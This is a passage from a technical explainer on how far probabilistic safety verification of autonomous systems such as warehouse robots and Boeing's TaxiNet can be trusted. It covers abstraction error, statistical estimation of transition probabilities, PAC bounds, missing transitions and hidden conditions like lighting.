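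An abstraction is sound if its result is an interval that provably contains the continuous model's value. One such interval is the computed probability plus or minus $Nh\delta V$. Another comes from an interval MDP, whose transition probability ranges cover every point in each cell. For the robot, the state "close" gets a collision chance between 0.001 and 0.039, and the 100-step result is the interval from 0.0010 to 0.0375. Modellers also use interval MDPs to express uncertainty from limited data.

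This interval is also safe against the effects of history. The calculation allows a different value from the range at every visit, so it covers a robot in the narrow aisle, a robot in the wide one, and any mixture. But an interval that wide is of little use to anyone deciding whether 2% is acceptable. Splitting "close" into equal cells narrows it:

| Cells for "close" | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
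|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 0.0102 | 0.0285 |
| 10 | 0.0176 | 0.0212 |
| 100 | 0.0192 | 0.0196 |

The lower rows assume that every cell gets an equal share of the encounters, whatever happened before. This is false with two aisles, because the robot spends the whole day at one end of the range. A sound model of that warehouse also needs ranges for the chance of entering each cell, or a state that records the aisle.

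The shape of the cells matters as well as their number. Bacci and Parker also checked a policy that must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular cells, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.63. With octagonal cells and otherwise the same settings, it was 0.0, which proves that the policy never fails in the model. The rectangles had grown so large that they overlapped the unsafe region, and the method counts a whole cell as failed if any point in it is unsafe. Without a shortcut that merges cells, the rectangles gave a bound of 0.006, but the run took 91 minutes instead of 30.

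Other models use a grid without stating the error it introduces. Lavaei and colleagues distinguish formal abstraction from the ordinary use of a grid to compute a numerical answer, which often comes without correctness guarantees. Such an answer may be very accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the number. The same paper points out that some guarantees limit how far the finite model's trajectories stray from the continuous ones. For a collision probability, the useful guarantee limits the error in the probability itself.

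If a report states no error, an easy test is to repeat the calculation with finer cells. Suppose the modeller always represents a cell by its nearest point. The robot's figure then drops from 0.0375 to 0.0285 with two cells, so the first result was clearly an artefact of the grid. It is encouraging if the figure doesn't change, but both grids may still ignore the same distinction. In the two-aisle warehouse, a model with a hundred cells for "close" and one state for "clear" still gives 0.997 for the shift, although the correct value is 0.624.

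### Abstractions learned from a simulator

Error formulas like the one above need the continuous model's equations, but often only a simulator is available. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, train neural networks to build the finite model from simulated runs. An encoder turns each continuous state into a short string of bits, which is a state of the finite model. Training also produces transition probabilities between the strings and a distilled policy, a simplified copy of the original that takes only the string as input. The guarantees apply only to the distilled policy, so deploying the original network would break the second condition.

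What the method bounds is an average. For a given state and action, the simulator produces one distribution over the next string and the learned model produces another. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The transition loss $L$ is the average of this distance over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. Over the same states,

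$$\text{average of } |v - \bar v| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma},$$

where $v$ is the value of the property in the simulator and $\bar v$ its value in the learned model.

These values are discounted, so an event at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37. For the original warehouse robot with no time limit, the discounted value is 0.019, even though a collision is certain to happen eventually. A reader who mistakes a discounted value for a plain probability will badly underestimate the risk.

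Because $L$ is an average over visited states, a small loss can hide a rare danger. Suppose the robot never collides in the learned model. The model would be wrong only in "close", by 0.02, and the robot spends about 1% of its steps there, so the loss would be about 0.0002. The formula then allows an error of about 0.0196, more than the entire discounted risk.

The losses in the published experiments are far larger. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training method and checked policies for five standard control tasks, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Putting their measured losses into the formula gives the third column:

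| Task | Transition loss | Bound on the average error | Failure value in the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

Two discounted failure values cannot differ by more than 1, so these bounds rule nothing out. An error bound of 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001.

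The learned models may still be good, because the method overestimates the loss. Measuring the distance between the two distributions directly is impractical, so for each simulated step the procedure records 1 minus the probability that the learned model assigned to what happened. Even a perfect model of a random system gets a positive score. A perfect copy of the warehouse model would score about 0.02, and the bound on its error would be about 2. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this effect in the 2021 paper. Collecting more data doesn't remove it, but only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated quantity. About 33,400 steps are enough to estimate that quantity to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence.

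A user normally wants the probability from the starting state, but the average gives little information about any single state. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error at the starting state by $L/(1-\gamma)$ times the average length of a run. With runs of 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a loss $L$ of at most one in a million. The paper also reports that the observed values were close to the model's predictions when the controller was tested on a grid with moving obstacles, which is better evidence for the model than the bound is.

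Anyone who has the simulator can also skip the abstraction. By the sampling formula given earlier, about 18,400 simulated runs of the distilled policy are enough to estimate its 100-step failure probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A checker can reuse the learned model for many properties without new runs, but plain simulation currently gives a much stronger guarantee for a single safety figure.

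Even an error bound of zero would relate the finite model only to the continuous model or simulator it was built from, not to the physical system. Users of Soudjani and colleagues' program enter the transition density themselves. Bacci and Parker assume that the equations of motion are known, and the five control tasks are software benchmarks. If the density describes a dry floor but the warehouse floor is wet, a finer grid brings the finite model closer to the dry-floor model without correcting the mismatch.

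## Check where the transition probabilities came from

The warehouse robot's probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 are invented. In a model that someone means to rely on, the fourth condition, that the transition probabilities are right, can be no more credible than the source of those probabilities. Modellers mostly get them from expert judgement, physics with an assumed noise term, counts from logged data, or a neural network trained to imitate the environment.

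### Where the numbers come from

An expert's estimate is based on experience, so a reader can ask what that experience was and how accurate the expert's earlier estimates were. "About 1 in 100" may only mean somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If the robot's 0.01 chance of getting close to something is that uncertain, the 100-step collision probability lies anywhere from 0.0020 to 0.165, a range that takes seconds to compute by running the checker at both ends.

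When the transition probabilities come from a physics model, the equations of motion are often well tested, but the noise distribution is often assumed. Engineers like the normal distribution because they can fit it from an average and a spread, but accidents depend on the tail. Suppose a robot aims to stop 30 centimetres short of a shelf, and its stopping point varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the errors are normal, it hits the shelf in 0.13% of stops. If they follow a heavier-tailed curve with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it hits the shelf in 0.69%. With a margin of 40 centimetres, the heavier-tailed curve gives about 97 times as many collisions as the normal one. Engineers could hardly tell the two curves apart from a few dozen test stops.

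Theorems about such simulators usually assume that this problem doesn't arise. In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) study policies trained on a family of simulators with linear equations and Gaussian noise. They prove a limit on how much worse such a policy performs in reality than the best possible policy, and this limit grows with the square root of the task's length. The proof assumes that the real system is a member of the family.

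Counting is more transparent, because the estimate for a transition is the number of times it occurred divided by the number of times the robot took that action in that state, and a report can print both numbers. But the logs have the least data on states and actions that are rare under the policy. In 200 close steps, the trained robot brakes about 196 times and accelerates about 4 times, yet accelerating causes about half of its collisions. If 2 of the 4 accelerations end in a collision, the 95% confidence interval for the probability that accelerating causes a collision runs from 0.07 to 0.93.

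Counting also gives probability 0 to anything that has not happened yet, so after 200 close steps without a collision, the robot in the model would never collide. Many modellers therefore add a small number to every count, which is called Laplace smoothing. Adding 1 turns 0 in 200 into 1 in 202, or 0.005, but that 0.005 comes entirely from the modeller's choice to add 1.

A neural simulator learns from logged transitions to predict the next state. Developers usually validate it by measuring its average accuracy on data held back from training. Like the average losses in the previous section, this average can hide bad predictions for rare, dangerous states. A table of counts shows a zero where there is no data, but a neural simulator still makes a prediction there, and its output may not indicate that the prediction is a guess.

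### When training finds the model's mistakes

Estimated transition probabilities can overstate the risk of some actions and understate the risk of others. Training searches for actions that do well in the model, so it favours those whose risk the model understates.

Suppose the robot can choose among ten braking patterns, all with a true collision risk of 0.02 in a close step. Engineers have tried each pattern 200 times. They would expect 4 collisions per pattern, but the counts vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten averages 1.3. Training picks the pattern with the lowest count. The model therefore gives this pattern a risk of about 0.0065, and the checker reports a 100-step probability of about 0.006 instead of 0.019. The result is about a third of what it should be because the engineers used the same data to choose the policy and to estimate its risk, even though the counts and the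 calculation are correct.

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, measured this kind of gap on small benchmark problems. They learned a model from sampled runs, computed a policy from it, and compared the policy's performance in the learned and true models. Policies computed from point estimates, a single best guess for each probability, were particularly likely to do worse in the true model than the learned model predicted. Policies computed for the worst case within a range of probabilities usually did at least as well as predicted.

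In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in a simulator to push a puck with a robot arm. On the real arm, it failed in all 6 trials. We can't tell from six trials whether the policy had learned to exploit particular errors in the simulator or the simulator was too imprecise for the task. Either way, a success probability computed in that simulator would have been a poor guide to performance on the real arm.

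The engineers can fix this by testing the policy on data they didn't use to choose it. If they try the chosen braking pattern another 200 times, they should again expect 4 collisions. They can also use confidence ranges that hold for all ten patterns at once. With 99.5% confidence for each pattern, the range for one that collided once in 200 tries extends to 0.040, which includes the true 0.02.

### How far a small error can move the answer

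A model has a row of next-state probabilities for each state and action. The total variation distance between a row and the true one is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. If the model gives a probability of 0.02 to a collision and 0.98 to a return to "clear", but the true values are 0.021 and 0.979, the distance is 0.001.

Now suppose that every row is within a distance $e$ of the truth, and imagine the model and the real warehouse running side by side from the same state, under the same policy. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) restates a standard fact about two such distributions: one can draw the two next states jointly, each with its correct probabilities, so that they differ with a probability of exactly the total variation distance. The two runs therefore still agree after one step with probability at least $1-e$. If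 they agree, the same argument applies to the next step, so they agree throughout $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^T$. In runs that agree throughout, the collision happens in both or in neither. The two collision probabilities can therefore differ by at most

$$1-(1-e)^T \;\le\; Te.$$

For $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the limit is 0.095, about five times the robot's 0.0194, so the bound allows a true probability anywhere from 0 to 0.115. To guarantee the robot's figure to within 0.001, every row would have to be within about 0.00001 of the truth.

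The left-hand form of the bound matters for long runs. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same idea of tracking how much two distributions still overlap, whereas the older proof adds up the errors step by step. For 2,000 steps with $e = 0.001$, adding up the errors gives a useless limit of 2, while tracking the overlap gives 0.865.

How close the true error comes to the limit depends on where the mistake is. Here is the robot's 100-step figure after a change of 0.001 in a single row:

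| Change | Collision within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0194 |
| From "close", collides with 0.021 instead of 0.02 | 0.0204 |
| From "clear", becomes close with 0.011 instead of 0.01 | 0.0213 |
| From "clear", collides at once with 0.001 instead of 0 | 0.1119 |

The last change brings the result almost to the limit, because the robot is clear in about 99% of its steps and a transition with probability 0.001 leads directly from there to the harm. The model omits this transition entirely, a fault the next section discusses. The other two changes shift the result by only 0.001 and 0.002, because the robot is rarely close or because getting close is usually harmless.

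A better limit weights each row's error by how often the policy uses the row. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) give versions of this limit for discounted rewards. For a collision within $T$ steps, the side-by-side argument limits the difference to the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits times the error in that state's row. Suppose only the "close" row is wrong, and the true collision risk there is 0.05, which makes the row's error 0.03. The robot makes about 0.98 moves from "close" in 100 steps on average, so the limit is 0.98 × 0.03, or 0.029. The actual difference is 0.028. The unweighted formula with $e = 0.03$ gives a limit of 0.95.

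Error bounds for total reward grow faster with the length of the run. Wagenmaker and colleagues quote the classic result that, if the reward at each step is at most 1, the best policy in the simulator collects at most $2H^2e$ less reward over $H$ steps on the real system than the best policy for that system. An early error can reduce the reward at every later step, whereas a collision is counted only once.

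Without a time limit, neither form of the bound that contains $T$ limits the error in the result, and small errors in the transition probabilities can have large effects. The robot that parks with probability 0.0001 per clear step has a 2/3 chance of colliding before it parks. If the true parking probability is 0.0002, the row is wrong by only 0.0001, but the correct collision probability is 1/2.

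### From a count to a range

If the 0.02 came from 4 collisions in 200 close steps, the standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true risks compatible with that count. The 95% interval runs from 0.0055, where the chance of seeing 4 or more collisions is 2.5%, to 0.050, where the chance of seeing 4 or fewer is 2.5%.

Running the model at each end gives 100-step probabilities of 0.0054 and 0.048, so the data are consistent with answers that differ by a factor of about nine.

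The 0.01 probably came from data too. Say the robot became close 200 times in 20,000 clear steps. To be 95% sure of both intervals, the modeller can allow each a 2.5% chance of being wrong, because the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the two chances (the union bound). The risk in a close step then lies between 0.0044 and 0.055, the chance of becoming close lies between 0.0085 and 0.0117, and the 100-step figure lies between 0.0037 and 0.062. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 4 collisions in the data.

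To estimate the 0.02 to within a tenth of its value, the engineers need about 18,800 close steps. The robot is close about once in every 100 steps, so at one step per second, collecting them takes about 65 eight-hour shifts of driving.

The choice of interval also matters. Many published guarantees use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but ignores how little the count of a rare event varies. For 4 occurrences in 200, it gives a range from 0 to 0.116, so the 100-step probability could be as high as 0.108. This bound is valid, but it is more than twice the Clopper–Pearson limit from the same data.

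### Many uncertain probabilities at once

A realistic model may have thousands of estimated transition probabilities. The modeller puts a range on each, which gives an interval MDP, and the solver computes the worst case. In each round of value iteration, it ranks a state's possible successors by danger and gives the most dangerous ones as much probability as the ranges allow, while keeping the total at 1. Reversing the order gives the best case. If someone is still choosing the policy, the solver can also search for a robust policy, the one with the best worst case. For a policy that is already trained, it only has to evaluate the two extremes.

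The union bound has a fairly small effect here. With 1,000 estimated transitions and 95% confidence overall, the upper limit for the robot's 4 collisions in 200 close steps rises from 0.050 to 0.094. Splitting the data has a larger effect. Suppose the modeller divides "close" into ten aisles, which the robot visits equally often. Each aisle has 20 close steps, and the 4 collisions happen in four different aisles. With a separate range for every aisle, the average of the upper limits is 0.29, and the worst-case 100-step figure is 0.25 instead of 0.048.

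If all ten aisles have the same floor and the robot has the same brakes everywhere, the modeller can assume that the risk is the same and pool the counts. A parametric MDP expresses such assumptions by writing transition probabilities as formulas with shared unknowns. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends the idea to formulas that are related but not identical. Suppose a radio message gets through with probability $\theta$ at one place and $\theta/2$ at another, and the data give ranges of 0.85 to 0.95 and 0.30 to 0.44. The second range limits $\theta$ to at most 0.88, so $\theta$ must lie between 0.85 and 0.88. With many unknowns, a program finds the values that satisfy all the ranges and uses them to tighten each range.

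Using the relations between the formulas can narrow the interval greatly. In one test, a simulated Mars rover received its commands over two unreliable satellite channels. From 100,000 sampled runs, and with 99.9% confidence, ordinary intervals placed the probability that the rover meets its goal between 0 and 0.797, even with identical formulas pooled. Using the relations narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515.

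The method also tests the model's assumed formulas. If the second range had been 0.30 to 0.40, no value of $\theta$ would have fitted both ranges. Schnitzer and colleagues treat such a contradiction as statistical evidence against the formulas. It could never be detected using a separate interval for each transition. But the absence of a contradiction is weak support for the formulas, especially when the ranges are wide.

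### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution for how plausible each value of the risk is before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. If every risk from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, then after 4 collisions in 200 steps there is a 95% probability that the risk lies between about 0.008 and 0.050. The modeller can draw many values from the updated distribution and run the checker on each. For the robot, the resulting 100-step figures average about 0.024.

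With rare events, the prior can outweigh the data. An engineer confident in the brakes might choose a prior equivalent to 1 collision in 1,000 earlier close steps. Adding the data gives 5 in 1,200, which lowers the 100-step figure to 0.004. A reader should ask for the result under at least one other prior.

Suilen and colleagues start from a range of priors. In their experiments, each uncertain probability begins between 0.0001 and 0.9999, with a weight of 5 to 10 observations. Their formula turns a count of 4 in 200 into a range of 0.019 to 0.067. The lower end is only just below the raw estimate of 0.02, while the Clopper–Pearson interval goes down to 0.0055, so this range should not be read as a 95% interval. They designed the method to find good policies quickly, and on their benchmarks it found them before the other methods did. If new data contradict the current range, the update gives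 the old range less weight, and the range can widen again.

### Two levels of confidence

Results for learned MDPs often come with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, such as "with 95% confidence, the probability of a collision within 100 steps is at most 0.048". The 0.048 means that, in the worst case the data allow, 48 in 1,000 drives end in a collision within those 100 steps. The 95% means that if many teams each collected 200 close steps and computed an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A team whose interval misses the true value has no guarantee, and nothing in its report shows that the interval missed.

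The limit depends on the chosen confidence level. At 99%, the same 4 collisions in 200 steps give a limit of 0.059. A lower limit may therefore reflect only a lower confidence level, so two limits can't be compared unless both confidence levels are stated.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) made such guarantees practical for properties without a time limit. Earlier methods could need more steps than a computer could take in the age of the universe. The new program samples runs, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the transition probabilities, and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the property holds. It ran for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems, with two levels of prior knowledge. When it was given the number of possible next states for each action, the final bounds were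 less than 0.01 apart on 15 of the 16 problems. When it was given only a lower limit on the smallest transition probability, they were less than 0.1 apart on just 6. The benchmarks were all computer models, which a program can sample far faster than a physical robot.

When the environment varies between deployments, the guarantee includes a third number. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) consider a drone that meets different wind conditions on different days. They train a policy on 300 sampled environments and verify it on another 300. For each verification environment, they learn an interval MDP from sampled flights and compute a lower limit on the drone's chance of reaching its target safely. The smallest of these 300 limits is the guaranteed probability. A theorem then gives the third number, an upper limit on the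 share of new environments in which the drone's chance could be lower than that.

For the drone, the guaranteed chance of success was 0.710, with 99% confidence that at most 2.7% of environments would have a lower chance. The share measured directly in simulation was 0.3%. If the guarantee holds, the chance of success in a randomly drawn new environment is at least 0.973 × 0.710, or about 0.69.

### What the guarantees assume

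These methods assume that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, and a robot's log can easily violate that assumption. In the two-aisle warehouse, the risk in a close step stays at either 0.039 or 0.001 all day. If all 200 close steps come from one day in the wide aisle, the most likely count is zero. The 95% interval then runs from 0 to 0.018 and excludes the long-run average of 0.02. The 200 steps give the engineers only one observation of how risk varies between aisles. Schnitzer and colleagues' drone method handles this kind of variation, but it needs many separately sampled environments, which here means many days.

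The process must also stay the same, but tyres wear and warehouses change their layouts. Suilen and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by swapping a benchmark's transition probabilities partway through learning. They left PAC intervals out of the experiment because such guarantees "lose all meaning" when the underlying distribution changes. Their own method adapted once they capped the weight of old data, but it has no comparable guarantee. A reader should at least check the dates of the data and whether anyone compared the older half with the newer half.

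Finally, most of these methods take the support as known, meaning the modeller has listed every transition that can occur. Suilen and colleagues assume this outright, and so do the drone method's interval models. Ashok and colleagues can do without the list, but they then get the much wider intervals described above. More data will narrow the range for every transition on the list, but it won't correct the model if the modeller left out a transition that can occur.

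## Check for missing states and hidden conditions

The fifth condition is that the model includes everything that can really happen. A model checker cannot test this. It follows only the transitions in the model, so anything the modeller left out has probability zero in the result. The probabilities of the transitions out of each state must also sum to 1, so the omitted event's share has gone to the events the model includes.

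The previous section showed how much a single missing transition out of "clear" can matter. Suppose the missing cause is forklifts, which hit the robot with probability 0.001 at every step, whether it is clear or close. To get through 100 steps, the real robot has to avoid both the forklifts and the collisions in the model, so its collision probability is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \times (1 - 0.0194) = 1 - 0.9048 \times 0.9806 = 0.113.$$

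This is almost six times the computed 0.0194, although every number in the model is right.

### Why wider ranges do not help

An interval MDP does not reliably allow for such surprises. With transition probability ranges estimated from 20,000 clear steps and 200 close ones, the robot's 100-step collision probability lay between 0.0037 and 0.062, well below 0.113. Wider ranges would eventually include 0.113, but only by exaggerating the danger from shelves. For some properties, no widening is enough. For example, the model gives a clear robot probability 0 of colliding on its very next step, whatever the ranges, because it has no transition from "clear" to "collision".

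*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines its model so that every range of transition probabilities either starts above zero or is exactly zero at both ends. This keeps the set of possible transitions the same for every choice of probabilities within the ranges, which the paper's checking algorithms require. A modeller who wants to allow for forklifts therefore has to add the transition, for instance with a range from one in a billion to 0.001.

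Probability ranges estimated from data can have the same gap. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) models a system that estimates its own position or its target's. One experiment collects 200 estimates for each cell of a grid. The algorithm computes a probability range only for the estimates that occurred in that cell, so an estimate that never occurred gets no range, although the usual 95% interval for 0 occurrences in 200 would run from 0 to 0.018. The paper checks that the model covers all the real runs it was compared with, but this check can't reveal an event that is absent from those runs too.

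### How much driving rules out a fault

If a fault has probability $p$ at each step, the chance that it stays hidden for $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. To bring this chance down to 5%, the engineers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

steps without the fault. For $p = 0.001$, that is 2,995 steps, or 50 minutes of driving at one step per second. A handy approximation is that after $n$ uneventful steps, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about $3/n$.

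Fifty minutes sounds cheap, but a limit of 0.001 per step still allows the 0.113 computed above. Here is what longer logs would allow, if the 0.0194 is right for everything in the model and any new event counts as a collision:

| Steps without a new event | 95% limit per step | Highest 100-step probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.113 |
| 20,000 | 0.00015 | 0.034 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.029 |
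| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.020 |

The last row takes more than ten eight-hour shifts.

These counts apply to faults that can occur at any step. If a fault occurs only when the robot is close, all 2,995 steps must be ones where it is close, and collecting them takes about 300,000 steps in total. Ruling out missing transitions for 1,000 combinations of state and action, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 9,900 steps for each combination instead of 2,995.

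The formula also assumes that steps are independent, so 3,000 steps from one dry morning are weak evidence about a roof that leaks on one day in twenty. A fault that creates a fourth state will also never appear in the log if the software assigns every sensor reading to the nearest of the three states.

### Estimating what has never been seen

Real logs usually contain a few oddities, such as a fallen pallet or a dead sensor, which help estimate how likely new kinds of event are. The Good–Turing estimator (1953) estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

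*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. If we remove one observation from the log, it would be new relative to the rest exactly when its kind occurs only once in the full log. Repeating this for every observation gives the share that would have been new.

Suppose engineers sort 20,000 logged steps into kinds of situation and find six kinds that occurred only once. The estimated chance of meeting a new kind of situation is then 6/20,000, or 0.0003 per step, which gives a 3% chance within 100 steps. If every new situation ended in a collision, the robot's collision probability would rise from 0.0194 to 0.048.

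The estimate can be far off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error for $n$ independent observations at about $0.61/n$. For 20,000 steps, this gives a typical error of 0.0055, around 18 times the estimate. The worst case involves many rare kinds, so the estimate from a log with only six singletons is probably closer to the truth. Still, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an estimate as small as 0.0003 is accurate.

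Dependence between steps is a more serious problem for robots, because something like a fallen pallet stays in view for a while. If each of the six odd situations lasts 30 steps, each appears 30 times in the log. No kind then occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0. Pananjady and colleagues construct a process that has a very large number of states and mostly stays in the one it is in. On average, at least three quarters of the probability belongs to states not yet seen, while the Good–Turing estimate averages a quarter or less. Collecting more data need not close the gap.

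For each step, their correction leaves out a window of nearby steps and checks whether the same kind of situation occurs elsewhere in the log. In the example, all 180 unusual steps now count as new, and the estimate becomes 180/20,000, or 0.009. The window has to be longer than the time over which the process's past state affects its current one. If a condition lasts for the whole log, no window is long enough to correct for it.

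All of these estimates depend on how the engineers sort situations into kinds. They also do not measure harm, since a new situation may be harmless, such as a pallet in a different colour.

### Assuming a smallest probability

Another group of methods assumes that every possible transition has at least some known probability, $p_{\min}$. For Markov chains, *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) uses only this assumption to get confidence bounds from sampled runs, without the number of states or a list of transitions. Ashok and colleagues use the same assumption for MDPs when the number of next states for each action is unknown. Before concluding that a run is trapped in a group of states, their program tries each action there often enough that an exit with probability $p_{\min}$ would almost certainly have appeared. The formula above gives the required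 number of tries, with $p_{\min}$ in place of $p$.

The program also has to allow for transitions that weren't observed, so it reduces each observed frequency by a safety margin and treats the leftover probability as unknown. For the lower bound, it assumes this leftover probability never leads to the event in question, and for the upper bound, it assumes it always does.

This caution makes the upper bound much looser. In 20,000 clear steps, the robot stayed clear 19,800 times and became close 200 times. If each estimate is allowed a 5% chance of error, the margin is 0.0087. Subtracting it from both estimates leaves a probability of 0.0173 unassigned at every clear step. If all of that counts as collisions, the upper bound on the probability of a collision within 100 steps is about 0.83. This helps explain why Ashok and colleagues' bounds were so much wider when their program wasn't given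 the number of next states. On a model of a wireless network, the upper and lower bounds were then 0.87 apart. Part of that width comes from crude statistical methods, which Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) call "quite naive" and set out to improve in *What Are the Odds?*.

Better statistics would not justify the choice of $p_{\min}$. Ashok and colleagues consider it a light assumption in many settings, because chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates and a program can read the smallest probability off a PRISM file. But a warehouse has no such file, and nothing rules out an event with a probability of one in a million per step. Setting $p_{\min}$ that low raises the requirement to about 3 million steps for each state and action.

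### TaxiNet: a camera replaced by a table

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. From each camera picture, a neural network estimates how far the plane is from the line and at what angle it is heading, and a controller then turns the plane left or right or keeps it straight. Nobody has a usable formula for every picture that a camera might take at an airport. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore replaced the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true situation. They filled it in from 11,108 labelled images. The part for the heading is:

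| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives the model's probabilities. A plane that is heading straight appears straight to the controller with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. A second table does the same for five positions, from far left to far right. Nine of the 34 entries in the two tables are zero, so nine kinds of misreading are impossible in the model.

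Some of these zeros matter. The network never placed a far-left plane on the right, but only 398 images show a plane that far left, so the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.0075. The error would be dangerous because the controller would usually respond by turning further left, and in the model, a far-left plane with a straight heading leaves the taxiway in one step if it turns left. The modeled chance of leaving the taxiway in one step from this state is 0.008. It would be 0.013 if the true error rate were 0.0075.

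Păsăreanu and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that the network doesn't confuse left with right. But in the same table, the network placed four of 2,693 slightly left planes on the right and four of 3,304 slightly right planes on the left. If it made the mistake equally often for planes on the far left, more than half of 398-image samples would contain no example.

The team also computed confidence intervals with a tool called FACT. They acknowledge that this analysis should give each unobserved transition its own unknown probability, but they left these transitions out because including them slowed the calculation from 6 seconds to 141 in one test. To justify this, they compared the intervals with and without the unobserved transitions at a horizon of 3 and found them nearly the same.

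That comparison could not have detected the problem on the far left. In the published model code, a horizon of 3 allows two moves. A plane that starts on the centreline needs two moves to reach the far left, so the run ends before a misreading there can have any effect. Even without the unobserved transitions, the confidence analysis did not get past a horizon of 4 within two hours, and 4 is the shortest horizon at which the plane can leave the taxiway. The point-estimate calculation took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30, but it has no error bars.

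### Bright days and dark days

Păsăreanu and colleagues also explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the images in the data set are independent draws from it. The Markov chain also draws each new reading independently of the previous one, given the plane's position. But on a real taxiway, consecutive pictures show nearly the same scene, so whatever confuses the network in one picture will probably confuse it in the next.

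In the same study, a safety check on the network's internal values rejects 17.9% of the images. The system takes another picture after each rejection, but aborts after ten rejections in a row. If the rejections are independent, the probability of aborting is about 3 in 100 million. But if the check rejects 90% of the pictures in some unusual scene, the probability there is 0.35.

Watson, Alur and colleagues split the images by lighting in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) and made a separate table for each half. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then computed the probability that the plane strays too far from the line or turns too sharply within 40 steps, divided into two periods of 20. The plane starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, and "worst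 case" means the least favourable start that meets this condition.

| First 20 steps, then next 20 | Worst-case error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled images throughout | 0.307 |

The pooled model picks the lighting again at random at every step, in proportion to the bright and dark images in the data set, as if the light at the airport could change 40 times during a short taxi. The true figure is about a tenth of 0.307 on a bright day and nearly twice 0.307 on a dark day.

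0.307 is a reasonable estimate of the average over many days. The accuracies imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of days were bright throughout and the rest dark, the average would be about 0.33. But that mix depends on when the pictures were taken, and an airport with long winter nights has a different mix. The average also hides the most useful finding, that an operator could avoid most of the risk by using the system only in good light.

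The order of the conditions matters too. Darkness is worse when it comes first, probably because good light lets the plane correct a poor start. When the plane only had to start near the centre, the gap widened to 0.570 against 0.371. A pooled model doesn't represent order, so it can't show this effect.

Lighting is a hidden condition, like the two aisles in the earlier example. It stays the same while the modelled state changes, and it affects every step. More recent methods can still miss it. Peper and colleagues put ranges on the network's error rates, but their system also draws a new realization of the environment at each step. When they test whether a model fits a new environment, they score every state and report the median. Nearly half of the states could fit badly without lowering that score. They chose the median because states with little data often get very low scores, but these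 may be the states where something is missing.

### A bound for any order of conditions

Usually nobody knows in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues have a rule for this case. The user looks for a restriction on where the plane may start, such that two things hold for each listed condition. The error probability during one 20-step period must be at most $\varepsilon$, and the planes that come through without an error must again satisfy the restriction. Then the error probability over $k$ periods, in any order, is at most

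$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

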